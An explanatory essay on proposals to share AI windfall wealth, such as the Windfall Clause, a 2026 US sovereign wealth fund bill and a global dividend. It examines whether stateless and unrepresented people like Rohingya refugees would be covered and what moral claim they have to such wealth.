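# Sharing AI windfall wealth with people no government represents

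## AI windfalls and the plans to share them

Artificial intelligence may make a small number of companies, and the countries that tax them, very rich. An AI windfall is a gain of this kind, in profits or asset values, large enough to matter to the whole world economy. Politicians, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to share a windfall with the public. Most of these plans would pay people through a national government, which would leave out stateless people, whom no state considers its nationals under its own law. It would also leave out people who have a nationality but whose government does nothing for them, such as refugees driven out by their own state.

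Most of the plans borrow ideas from oil-rich places. A sovereign wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund that saves windfall income and spends part of its value or return each year under a rule. A resource dividend is a regular, equal cash payment to each member of a population, funded by income from a shared resource such as oil. Alaska has both. The usual warning, also drawn from oil, is the resource curse. Economists and political scientists have found that some countries with large resource income end up poorer, less democratic or more violent than expected, though they disagree about how far this pattern extends.

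### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that AI companies sign contracts binding them to give away a rising share of their profits if they ever earn a windfall. It defines a windfall as yearly profits of about 1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Companies would sign long before they earned anything on that scale. The money would go to an outside body, the distributor, which would spend it for the common good.

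Signing costs a company little in expectation because it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues use this point to answer the legal objection that directors of an American corporation must act in its interest and may not promise its profits to strangers. A promise with such a low expected cost can meet that standard if it also earns goodwill with staff, customers and governments.

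The payments work like income tax bands. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so the company always keeps more by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their rates only as an illustration. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD estimates world output will be $268 trillion (both figures in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate owed on that slice | Profit in the slice, 2060 case | Payment |
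|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. No company has yet earned that much. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits reached even the second band. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output.

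Today's AI companies are also far below the 1% mark. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes in $50 billion a year. That is about 0.04% of world output, taken as roughly $120 trillion. The 1% mark would be $1.2 trillion, or 24 times as much. The clause counts only profit, and OpenAI would owe nothing even if all $50 billion were profit.

Anna Yelizarova objects in *The Missing Institution* that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and can put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and would count the consolidated profits of the whole corporate group, so that a signatory could not hide its earnings in a subsidiary. Reinvestment is harder to address, because a company that spends all its income on developing the next model reports little profit, however valuable it becomes.

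Shares in an AI company can be valuable before the company makes a profit. Private investors value OpenAI at more than $850 billion because of the profits they expect later. A plan that takes shares can collect wealth years earlier than one that waits for profits, and the main American proposals of 2026 take shares.

### The national plans of 2026

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious of these plans, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), on 18 June 2026. The bill would place a one-time tax, paid in newly issued shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Each company would issue enough shares for the Treasury to own half the company's shares afterwards, so a firm with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million.

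The bill defines AI businesses broadly, including data centres, the chips and computers inside them, large AI models and advanced robotics. That breadth helps explain the size of the fund, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated at $7 trillion at current valuations in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Half of OpenAI would supply only about $430 billion of that.

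A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, and Sanders's office expects this to pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. That figure is about right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,000 each for 350 million people. It is less clear whether the fund would have the cash. The bill bars distributions that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come largely from dividends, which companies that lose money rarely pay.

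The bill does not define who counts as a recipient. Its spending clause provides for "direct payments to the American people" and for a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States", and leaves Congress to decide how. The two phrases cover different people. The first includes an American living in Paris but, on most readings, not a stateless person living in Ohio, while the second includes the stateless person but not the American.

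Descriptions of the bill also differ on who would benefit. Sanders's office wrote of "everyone in America", while a summary of the bill under the same title, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, promises a high standard of living to "every American". Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described dividends to taxpayers. Because $350 billion would cover all residents, citizens or not, Congress would have to choose who qualifies.

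Whatever it chose, the payments would reach far fewer people than the argument for them covers. Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, and the bill's findings state that the resulting wealth "must benefit humanity". Writers in Lagos and Dhaka contributed to that knowledge too, but the bill would pay them nothing.

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that "provides every citizen" with a stake in AI-driven growth, and Sanders quotes that phrase in the bill as evidence of industry support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar suggestion in 2021, in which large corporations would put shares into a public fund that could make annual payments to all US citizens. Altman met Sanders in June 2026 and told him that 50% was too much, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*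 (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026).

The stake OpenAI has in mind is much smaller. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1% to 5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, drawing on a Financial Times report of July 2026, valued the full 5% at more than $40 billion. OpenAI wants every leading American developer to put the same proportion into a shared fund modeled on Alaska's. If the fund paid out 5% a year, as Sanders's would, OpenAI's contribution could provide about $2.1 billion a year, or roughly $6 for each person in the United States.

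President Donald Trump has welcomed the general idea, telling reporters in June that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". His administration already holds a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* described a fund that would pay American citizens directly. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the shares might instead go into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The choice affects who is eligible, because a child needs a Social Security number to have a Trump Account.

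Taking shares creates a conflict of interest that a tax on profits would not. Axios pointed out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Sanders would accept that conflict to gain control, and the bill would put the fund's representatives on company boards. OpenAI's talks with the White House have so far been about money rather than control.

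The national approach is not only American. In Britain the Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a fund for the United Kingdom.

None of the American plans is law. Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In late August, IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) reported a warning from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, that the bill could face constitutional challenges. As of December 2026, both chambers have a few weeks to pass the bill before it lapses at the end of the current Congress in early January. By July, OpenAI's talks with the administration had lasted more than a year, but people who knew of them still described them as conceptual. The plan under discussion may also need an act of Congress.

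### A dividend for everyone

Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, proposes a global dividend of recurring payments to individuals, on the principle that every person has a legitimate claim to a share of the value AI creates. The institution paying it might resemble a sovereign wealth fund that holds its assets for all of humanity. The dividend would first provide an income floor for the poorest communities, then reach more people as money came in.

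The $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for would come to about $43 a year each if it were split among all 8.2 billion people. If it went to the poorest 800 million first, they would get about $440 each, a large sum for someone who lives on two or three dollars a day.

Yelizarova argues for sharing AI's gains across borders because the countries most exposed to AI often lack the tax base and bargaining power to cushion the harm. She cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which $1.7 trillion would reach the Global South outside China. If each country shared only its own gains, most of the money would stay in China and countries outside the Global South. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue for a contract over a tax on the grounds that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them.

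However, a global fund cannot tax anyone, so it needs other sources of money. Yelizarova suggests several and acknowledges the weakness of each.

Shares in AI companies would give the fund a legal claim on future value that is harder to evade than a pledge of profits. But the fund would have to acquire them early, before anyone knows whether the value will go to AI laboratories, cloud providers, chipmakers or companies that automate their own work. A global fund would also have to persuade companies to hand over shares, whereas Sanders could compel them to.

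Another suggestion is that large companies that replace much of their workforce with AI should pay into the fund, and that AI providers should make payment a condition of access to their best systems. This depends on the providers all keeping that condition, but any provider that dropped it would gain customers.

Governments could also tax AI-driven productivity gains or capital income and pass part of the proceeds to an international fund. This is the only one of the three options that would compel payment, but voters will want a large new source of revenue spent at home, as the American plans of 2026 propose. Yelizarova answers that crises change what governments will accept, as when 44 nations met at Bretton Woods in 1944 and designed the IMF and the World Bank. That is a reason to have a design ready, but a weaker reason to expect that anyone will pay for it.

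### People with no country

Each of these plans has a membership rule, written or unwritten, that decides who may receive a payment. A useful test of a rule is whether it would cover a Rohingya refugee in a camp in Bangladesh, whom neither Myanmar nor Bangladesh accepts as a citizen. Several million people are stateless, and many of them are in a similar position.

OpenAI's plan for an American fund would pay "every citizen," so a stateless person would receive nothing, as would most of the world's people. But a Kenyan or a Bolivian has a government that could start its own fund, tax the AI companies that sell there, or bargain for a share. If every country copied OpenAI's plan word for word, the Kenyan and the Bolivian would both be paid, but the stateless person would still receive nothing.

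The other phrase in Sanders's bill, "every man, woman and child in the United States", would be a better model for other countries. It is based on where a person lives, so it would cover the stateless resident of Ohio. It would cover the refugee in Bangladesh only if Bangladesh agreed to count the people in the camps as part of its population and to pay them.

The Windfall Clause does not tie payment to citizenship. O'Keefe and colleagues want the money spread widely across regions and nationalities, but the distributor would decide where it goes. Of the plans discussed here, only the global dividend would include stateless people by right. Yelizarova writes of "personhood-based entitlements" but concedes that the law to support them does not yet exist. Yelizarova also does not explain how someone without identity papers would enrol, or who would hand over the money. If the fund paid governments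 and left them to pay their own citizens, a Rohingya refugee's share would go to the government of Bangladesh or Myanmar, and neither recognises her as a citizen.

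## Who counts as having no government to represent them

A fund limited to stateless people, such as Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, would miss many others whose governments would never pass on their share. It would also include some stateless people whose country of residence already treats them much like citizens. The legal definition of statelessness is still the place to start, because states have agreed on it.

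### What statelessness is

Article 1 of the *1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers a national "under the operation of its law". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, regards this definition as customary law, which applies even to states that never joined the treaty. The convention also requires member states to give stateless people lawfully on their territory the same public relief as their own nationals.

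In its handbook on the convention (2014), UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, explains that someone whom a state's authorities treat as a foreigner does not count as its national, even if the written law makes that person a citizen. A state that routinely refuses a group the identity papers it gives its nationals probably does not consider the group's members nationals. People are stateless from the moment they fit the definition, even without a certificate, and few countries have a procedure for recognising them.

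Most stateless people have never left the country where they were born. They are usually stateless because a nationality law excludes them or officials apply the law unfairly. UNHCR reported in August 2026 that women in 24 countries still cannot pass their nationality to their children on equal terms with men. Governments can also take nationality away, as Kuwait has done to tens of thousands of people since 2024.

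Statelessness is different from being a refugee, though people often confuse the two. A refugee is someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there, for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. Most refugees have a nationality; a Ukrainian in Germany, for example, is still a citizen of Ukraine. A stateless person who has never left their home country is not a refugee.

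Undocumented migrants lack permission to live in a country, which is different from lacking a nationality. A missing birth certificate or identity card does not make someone stateless either. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and most of them are citizens of some country. The World Bank warns in *Building Statelessness-Sensitive ID Systems* (2026) against equating identity papers with nationality, since some national identity systems require proof of citizenship and others do not. But a child whose birth was never registered may later be unable to prove a claim to any nationality.

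People living under an authority that other states do not recognise are not necessarily stateless. UNHCR's handbook starts from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, under which a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Wide recognition is strong evidence of statehood, but a state can exist without it. UNHCR warns officials not to let their own government's foreign policy decide whether a territory is a state. It also presumes that a state survives the collapse of its government, so a civil war does not by itself make anyone stateless.

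The definition of statelessness leaves out people who have a nationality but get no effective protection from it. Lawyers call some of them de facto stateless. At a UNHCR expert meeting in 2010, many participants wanted to limit that term to people outside their country who cannot, or for good reason will not, seek its protection. Others argued that a nationality can be just as ineffective at home. No treaty sets out how states must treat de facto stateless people. The broader view makes more sense for deciding who should receive a payment, because a government can withhold money from a citizen at home as easily as from one abroad.

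### Two questions for a fund

A person is unrepresented if no government both accepts responsibility for them and acts on it. For a fund that pays through governments, this means anyone whom no government accepts as its own, and anyone who would not receive money paid to their government.

Officials in many countries steal or delay payments, so a test based only on whether money reaches people would count much of humanity as unrepresented. A citizen who receives 80 cents of each dollar still has a government, though a bad one. A better test is whether the government would withhold money from someone because of who they are or where they live. Applying this test takes judgement, and a fund that published its judgements would offend governments whose cooperation it needs. The legal definition of statelessness avoids that problem but excludes persecuted citizens.

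| Group | Does a government accept them as its own? | Would money paid to that government reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Rohingya in Bangladesh | No | There is no such government to pay |
| Palestinians in Lebanon | Palestinian leaders do, but cannot take them in | Doubtful |
| Sahrawis in the Algerian camps | Yes, but most states do not recognise it | Uncertain |
| Afghans under the Taliban | Yes | Unevenly, and least reliably to women |
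| People in Somaliland | Yes, both Somaliland and Somalia | Probably from Somaliland, doubtful from Somalia |
| People in Taiwan | Yes | Yes from Taipei, no from Beijing |
| Undocumented migrants | Usually, their home country | Often not while they live abroad |
| Citizens their own state persecutes | On paper | Often not |

The Rohingya in Bangladesh are the clearest case. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against them, according to Hindustan Times' *Bangladesh seeks Thailand's support to repatriate Rohingya refugees to Myanmar* (2026). Reuters' *World Court says Myanmar must allow safe return of Rohingya refugees* (2026) reported that the court also required Myanmar to let refugees return safely. But a right to return does not include citizenship. In a study by BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, 82% of young Rohingya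 wanted to go back if they received citizenship and equal rights, bdnews24.com (2026) reported.

Bangladesh registers Rohingya refugees with UNHCR but treats their stay as temporary. Its state minister for foreign affairs wants to secure their safe return to Myanmar within 12 to 18 months, according to Bangla Mirror's *Dhaka eyes Rohingya repatriation within 18 months* (2026). Even money sent directly to a refugee might not arrive. Ro Mujif Khan, a stateless Rohingya in Bangladesh, told The National (2024) that he could not open a bank account to receive payment for his freelance work.

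**Palestinians in Lebanon.** UNSW, an Australian university, traces their position to the 1948 war, when an estimated 750,000 Palestinians fled or were forced from their homes. Israel's 1952 nationality law confirmed that the citizenship they had held under British rule had ended, and most of those who had fled could not become Israelis. Neighbouring countries took them in temporarily, but for the most part only Jordan offered citizenship.

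The United Nations recognises the Palestine Liberation Organization as the representative of the Palestinian people, and many states recognise a State of Palestine. Palestinians in Lebanon therefore have leaders who claim to represent them. But those leaders do not govern in Lebanon and cannot bring the refugees home, so money paid to the leaders might never reach a family in Beirut.

A separate UN agency, UNRWA, provides schools, clinics and relief to Palestinian refugees. The 1954 convention does not apply to people who receive help from a UN agency other than UNHCR, so a Palestinian in Lebanon can fit the definition of a stateless person and still not be covered.

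UNRWA could be a channel for payments, but its register includes people who live outside the country where they are registered. UNHCR's *Global Trends Forced Displacement in 2025* gives 486,300 Palestinian refugees registered in Lebanon at the end of 2024 and 228,300 resident there a year later. The figure fell because a new method separates residents from people on the register. Paying by the old register could have sent more than half of Lebanon's share to people who did not live there.

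**Sahrawis.** The people of Western Sahara live under two authorities. Morocco controls most of the territory and treats its inhabitants as Moroccans, whether or not they accept that. In neighbouring Algeria, the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, runs refugee camps and a government in exile that belongs to the African Union. That government accepts the refugees as its own, but most states do not recognise it, and a fund with Moroccan or American backing might refuse to pay it. A payment to Morocco on behalf of all Sahrawis would not reach the camps.

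**Afghans under the Taliban.** Few states recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's lawful government, but Afghanistan is still a state and the Taliban accept Afghans as its nationals, so Afghans are not stateless. The difficulty is distributing the money fairly. The Taliban bar girls from secondary school and women from most jobs, so they might not pay men and women equally.

Somaliland and Taiwan both have working governments that few states recognise. Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991, but Somalia still claims its people as Somalis. A fund that paid only through UN member states would send Somaliland's share to Mogadishu, which does not control the territory. Under the same rule, Taiwan's share would go to Beijing, although Taiwan taxes its own people and pays their pensions. Taiwan is also home to the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it could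 start its own AI fund. People in both places have a government, so they would be unrepresented only if the fund chose not to deal with it.

**Undocumented migrants.** A Bolivian citizen who cleans offices in Madrid without a work permit would receive nothing if Bolivia paid only its residents and Spain paid only legal residents. She would receive something if Bolivia paid citizens wherever they lived and its consulates served her. Whether she is unrepresented depends on both countries' membership rules, and either country could fix the problem.

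**Persecuted citizens** have a nationality and often the papers to prove it. Uyghurs in Xinjiang, for example, are Chinese citizens, but the Chinese government has held large numbers of them in detention camps. A state can oppress people and still pay their pensions, so a fund would have to look at both how the state treats them and how it handles their money.

Formal acceptance can also come long before it makes much difference. An estimated 120,000 Kurds in Syria lost their nationality through a 1962 census. A presidential decree annulled that measure in January 2026, but only about 9,000 people had applied for nationality under the decree by June, according to UNHCR's *Update on statelessness, including the Global Alliance* (2026).

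In most of these cases, the person has a government but would not receive the money. Some stateless people, however, would receive it. Under rules that Thailand issued in June 2025, about 99,000 stateless people have received permanent residence, with a path to citizenship after five years. Until they become citizens, no state considers them its nationals, but they would receive any dividend Thailand paid to all permanent residents. A test based on statelessness alone would wrongly count them as excluded.

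### How many people there are

UNHCR publishes the standard counts of stateless people and refugees each June. At the end of 2025 it reported 4.5 million stateless people, of whom 1.8 million were Rohingya. About 1.2 million Rohingya were refugees in Bangladesh. The other large stateless populations were in Côte d'Ivoire (931,000), Thailand (about 610,000) and Myanmar (519,600). UNHCR also reported 41.6 million refugees. That total includes 6 million Palestinians under UNRWA's care and several million people without formal refugee status whom UNHCR classes as needing international protection.

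UNHCR believes the true number of stateless people is much higher than its total of 4.5 million, which draws on data for only 100 countries. The Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Global Overview* says some countries report only some of the stateless people they know about. An older UNHCR paper listed China, India, Indonesia and Nigeria among the countries that did not report at all. Together they held 42% of the world's population.

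Better surveys would not easily close the gap. As *Improving official statistics on stateless people* explains, people who know they are stateless may hide it from officials for fear of the consequences. Others do not know they are stateless, because few of their neighbours have birth certificates either. The governments most willing to run surveys tend to be those already trying to solve the problem. When counting improves, the total rises. Much of the 2025 increase in Bangladesh came from fingerprint and other biometric enrolment of Rohingya who had arrived in earlier years.

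UNHCR's count of stateless people includes people of undetermined nationality, who have no proof of citizenship but may turn out to have a claim to one. Many of them are probably not stateless, which would inflate the count, but this is unlikely to outweigh the undercount from having no data for about half the world's countries.

The best higher estimate is more than 15 million, from the Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion, a research and advocacy group, in *The World's Stateless* (2014). The institute added three figures:

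- at least 10 million stateless people within UNHCR's statelessness mandate, which was UNHCR's own estimate at the time;
- at least 1.5 million stateless refugees, whom UNHCR then counted only as refugees;
- around 3.5 million stateless Palestinian refugees.

The institute relied mainly on desk research and did no new counting. Two-thirds of its total is UNHCR's figure of 10 million. The institute pointed out in *Statelessness in numbers* (2019) that UNHCR left this figure out of its annual report for 2018. UNHCR had described the method behind the figure as neither robust nor transparent, and by 2024 it held that the data could not support any reliable global estimate, as Dawn (2024) reported.

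The estimate does not depend entirely on that figure, because the institute also added up numbers from separate sources. It began with the 3.5 million people in UNHCR's statistics for 2013, then added about 2.5 million from other published estimates and 2.1 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza who were never displaced and whose nationality was unclear. That makes about 8 million, and the two groups of refugees bring the total to about 13 million. Only the remaining 2 million or so of the estimate rests on a judgement about missing data.

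*Statelessness in numbers* repeated the estimate of "at least 15 million" stateless people because the institute had seen no evidence of a large change. It also estimated that at least 70,000 children are born stateless each year. In 2025 only 46,100 stateless people acquired a nationality or had one confirmed. Fifteen million is a reasonable planning figure, but it is rough and more than a decade old.

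The refugee and stateless totals overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. A Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh appears in both, and about 1.6 million of the 4.5 million stateless people are also displaced, either abroad or within their own country. UNRWA's 6 million Palestinian refugees are in the refugee total but mostly absent from the stateless one. Adding them all to the stateless total would be wrong, because many of those in Jordan are Jordanian citizens. Adding the institute's 1.5 million stateless refugees to today's 4.5 million would also count some people twice, since UNHCR now includes the Rohingya in Bangladesh in that figure.

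Even a total without double counting would not give the number of unrepresented people. It would include a refugee in Germany who receives the same benefits as her neighbours and omit a persecuted citizen who never left home. Nobody has published a count based on both questions, and the answer to the question about money would change with every new government.

A fund could still budget for them. As an illustration, each person would receive $43 a year if Sanders's hoped-for $350 billion went to the whole world. The 4.5 million stateless people whom UNHCR counts would together receive about $190 million. For 15 million people, the amount would be about $645 million, less than 0.2% of the $350 billion. Adding all 41.6 million refugees, without correcting for overlap, would bring it to about $2.4 billion, or 0.7%. A fund could set aside the highest of these amounts at little cost to anyone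 else, and adjust it as it found and enrolled people.

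## Do people without a government have a claim to AI wealth?

A global fund could include people without a government at little cost, but that does not mean anyone owes them the money. Leaving out a Rohingya refugee is at worst ungenerous unless she has a claim to a share of AI wealth. If she does, the fund wrongs her, even if it spends the money on something worthwhile.

Supporters of sharing AI wealth can appeal to humanity's shared knowledge, common ownership of the earth, compensation for harm, or need. Need is the most secure basis for including people without a government. Common ownership of the earth gives stateless people an unusually strong claim, but only to a small part of AI wealth.

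### Shared inheritance

Companies train AI models on enormous amounts of human writing, images and code, and nobody alive made more than a tiny part of it. The argument from shared inheritance adds two moral premises: that humanity's recorded knowledge belongs to everyone, and that anyone who profits from what belongs to everyone owes everyone a share. If both are true, AI companies owe something to every person, regardless of nationality.

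Sanders defends the American bill on these grounds, although it would pay Americans and not the rest of humanity. Adding the principle that each country should collect a share for its own people would cover everyone except those no country counts as its own.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that anyone who uses common knowledge owes payment for it. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics does not owe the world part of her fee. Every product depends on inherited knowledge, so if using that knowledge created equal ownership, everything would belong equally to everyone, including the shirts a refugee tailor sews in a camp. Using knowledge, unlike pumping oil, also leaves just as much for everyone else.

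Knowledge is only one of the things a model needs, and it would be hard to say how much of the profit comes from it. The model would be worthless without the training text, but it would also be worthless without the chips or the engineers, so by that reasoning one could attribute the whole profit to any of the three.

A defender can reply that AI competes with the people whose work it learned from, whereas the bridge does not compete with physicists. The defender can also drop the claim of equal ownership and argue only that the companies did not earn the whole gain, because so much of it came from other people's work. This weaker argument is convincing, but it shows only that the companies have no right to keep everything. It does not settle whether the rest should go to Americans, to the poor or to everyone equally.

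### Common ownership of the earth

Nobody made land, oil or minerals. Some philosophers conclude that nobody has a greater natural right to them than anyone else, and that people who take more than their share should compensate those who get less.

As a left libertarian, Hillel Steiner believes that people own themselves and have equal claims to natural resources. *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011) describes Steiner's Global Fund, which would tax the full rental value of natural resources and divide the proceeds equally. For land, this is the rent a plot would fetch without buildings and other improvements people have added. Steiner's *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (2009) concludes that each person is entitled to an unconditional grant of capital. Because the entitlement belongs to the individual, a stateless person has the same claim as a Norwegian citizen.

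In *Eradicating Systemic Poverty*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes a smaller Global Resources Dividend. Governments would keep control of the resources in their territory but pay a small part of the value of any they used or sold. Pogge compares the stake of the world's poor to preferred stock, which pays its holder but carries no vote on how to run the business. A dividend of 1% of world income would have raised over $450 billion in 2005. Part of it could come from a $2 charge on each barrel of oil, which would add about five cents to the price of a gallon of fuel. In *Allowing the Poor to Share the Earth* (2011), Pogge presents the dividend as a modest step that many people could accept, in contrast to Steiner's fully just regime.

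Pogge's rules for spending the money are less favourable to people without a government. The fund would reward governments for reducing poverty, either by giving their countries more money or by letting the governments handle more of it themselves. Where rulers want to keep their subjects poor, the fund could pay people in cash or work through UN agencies and charities. But if it could not use the money effectively in a country, it would spend it elsewhere, so people under the most hostile governments might get nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Pogge's premise that the poor own an inalienable stake, because owners do not lose their share when it becomes difficult to deliver. To be consistent with that premise, the fund would have to hold their money until it could pay them.

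Mathias Risse defends a weaker form of common ownership, in which everyone must have a chance to meet their basic needs from the earth's resources but nobody is entitled to an equal share. He thinks states may control territory on terms they can justify to the people they keep out, so a country that leaves much of its land and resources unused should admit more immigrants.

Stateless people have an especially good case on any of these views. Even a very poor citizen usually has a country where she may live and a government that controls its resources, however badly. Bangladesh lets a Rohingya refugee live on its land only temporarily, and Myanmar, where she came from, denies her citizenship. She is shut out of the common resources more completely than almost anyone else. On Risse's view, though, she may be owed a place to live more than a payment.

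The earth's resources are also hard to value. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown defends the principle that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the resources' monetary value. But a mountain may be worth a great deal to a mining company for its copper and much more to the people who hold it sacred, and no market price reflects both.

In *Natural Resources*, Chris Armstrong rejects the idea that equality requires equal shares of the benefits from natural resources. He argues that these resources are not special enough to justify a separate rule for dividing them. His objection may help the case for sharing AI wealth, because if oil is not special, it matters less that AI is unlike oil.

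AI is mostly unlike oil. People made the models, so the models fall outside Steiner's fund, which covers things nobody produced. But data centres use land, water, minerals and energy, and a resource dividend could apply to those. For example, if the world's data centres used 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and paid half a cent per kilowatt-hour, the charge would raise $5 billion, or about 60 cents for each person on earth.

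Steiner's theory also treats what people leave at death as unowned, and much of the text that trains AI models was written by people who are now dead. But this adds little to a claim on AI wealth, because a tax on rental value collects money only from things that are scarce. Anyone may copy Darwin's books for free, so their rental value is zero. AI companies earn their profits largely from scarce chips, scarce engineers and a head start over competitors. Common ownership of the earth therefore supports a claim to part of AI's costs, such as the value of the land and energy it uses, but gives little support for a claim to the profits.

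### Compensation for lost work and used data

Someone who harms another person, or takes what is hers, ordinarily owes her compensation. If AI companies have used people's work without permission, or wrongly caused them to lose their jobs, they owe those people money. This argument doesn't depend on a theory about what belongs to humanity. A stateless novelist whose books a company used without permission has the same claim as a French novelist.

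Losing a job to AI is a weaker ground for complaint than having one's work used to train it. Carmakers put coachmen out of work and did not compensate them, because losing customers to a better or cheaper product is not usually a wrong. Governments pay unemployment benefits without deciding that any employer misbehaved. The complaint is stronger when a company trains a system on someone's work and then sells the system as her replacement. A translator in that position can object to both the use of her published translations and the loss of her income.

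Compensation would miss many stateless people because it depends on advantages they would need to have had already. A person who was never allowed to take a job cannot show that she lost one. A community whose language has little writing online has contributed little data, so payments based on the amount of text used would give it almost nothing. Even stateless people who do work may be unable to prove it. Ro Mujif Khan, the Rohingya freelancer who could not open a bank account in Bangladesh, might lose every client to AI and have no employment record to show a court.

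A broader claim to compensation would cover lost job prospects. Online work is one of the few kinds of work people can sometimes do without a permit, and AI may remove much of it. This claim fits stateless people better, but nobody can say which jobs a particular refugee would otherwise have found. Compensation is therefore a poor basis for a general dividend, though it is a good reason to pay identifiable writers, artists and workers, including stateless ones.

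### Need

The argument from need does not depend on a theory of ownership. Some people lack food, clean water or medicine, and others could provide these without becoming badly off themselves. If people in that position ought to help, so should anyone who holds an AI windfall, because a windfall makes helping unusually easy. The argument covers everyone in need, whether or not a state accepts them.

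Pogge accepts that this duty to help is easy to establish but warns that many people treat it as weak and feel free to give to their church, their old university or cancer research instead. He illustrates the difference between helping and justice with an imaginary population on Venus. If we discovered that these people were very poor and we did nothing, we would fail in a duty to help, but we would not be doing them an injustice, because we had no part in making them poor.

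Pogge argues that the poor on earth are in a different position because rich countries shape the rules they live under. One such rule lets whoever holds power in a country borrow in its name and sell its resources. The point is even clearer for stateless people, because states divide almost all the habitable land among themselves and each decides whom to accept as a member. People whom every state rejects are poor partly because of that system, and the governments that uphold it owe them more than charity. But states owe this debt, and the argument does not explain why AI companies should pay it.

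Need is not a reason to favor a stateless person over an equally poor citizen of Malawi, or to use AI profits rather than oil profits. But a fund based on need would still have to treat the two people alike, so it could not justify paying the Malawian and refusing the stateless person because she lacked papers.

A claim based on need ends when the need is met, so it supports an income floor rather than a permanent equal share. For example, it would give nothing to a stateless engineer with a good salary in Berlin.

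### Justice among fellow citizens

Some philosophers accept a duty to relieve severe need abroad but deny that economic justice extends any further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) traces the modern debate to John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. He did not apply this principle between countries.

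In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls set out eight principles for relations between whole societies, which he called peoples. They include respect for human rights and a duty to assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. That duty ends once a society can govern itself decently, however much richer other societies remain.

Rawls opposed making one people compensate another for differences in wealth. His main reason was that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and its decisions about matters such as saving and education, and he thought compensation would show a lack of respect for those decisions. This reasoning may hold between Denmark and Portugal, but it does not apply to a person whom no people accepts, such as a Rohingya refugee, who had no part in Myanmar's decisions or Bangladesh's.

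Rawls also wanted every person to live in a well-ordered society. Someone without a state is as far from that goal as anyone, so his theory gives her a strong claim, but mainly to membership in some society. In the meantime, the human rights Rawls listed would entitle her to a material minimum.

Thomas Nagel went further in his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice", arguing that duties of economic justice arise only under a shared state, which forces people to obey its laws and does so in their name. Because citizens are subject to the laws and jointly responsible for them, they owe one another a justification for the inequalities the laws produce. People who do not share a state have only humanitarian duties to one another, such as preventing starvation and murder. On this view, Americans may owe a refugee in Bangladesh emergency relief but not a dividend from AI wealth.

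This leaves open who owes justice to the refugee. Bangladesh governs her daily life through its police, courts and camp rules. If it does not govern in her name, it seems to escape any duty of economic justice to her because it excluded her. Notes from a class discussion in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) raise the same difficulty about dictatorships. People there have less say in the laws and so appear to have a weaker claim to equality, which the notes call "a perverse result".

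Nagel allows that colonial subjects can have claims of justice, because a colonial government expects them to uphold its laws and professes to serve their interests. The state where an unrepresented person lives also expects her to treat its laws as binding. If that is enough to give her a claim, a stateless resident of Ohio has a claim to any dividend that her American neighbours receive. The refugee in Bangladesh has a claim against Bangladesh, which has little AI wealth to share. Nagel's theory thus supports paying by residence over paying by citizenship, but it does not support payments across borders.

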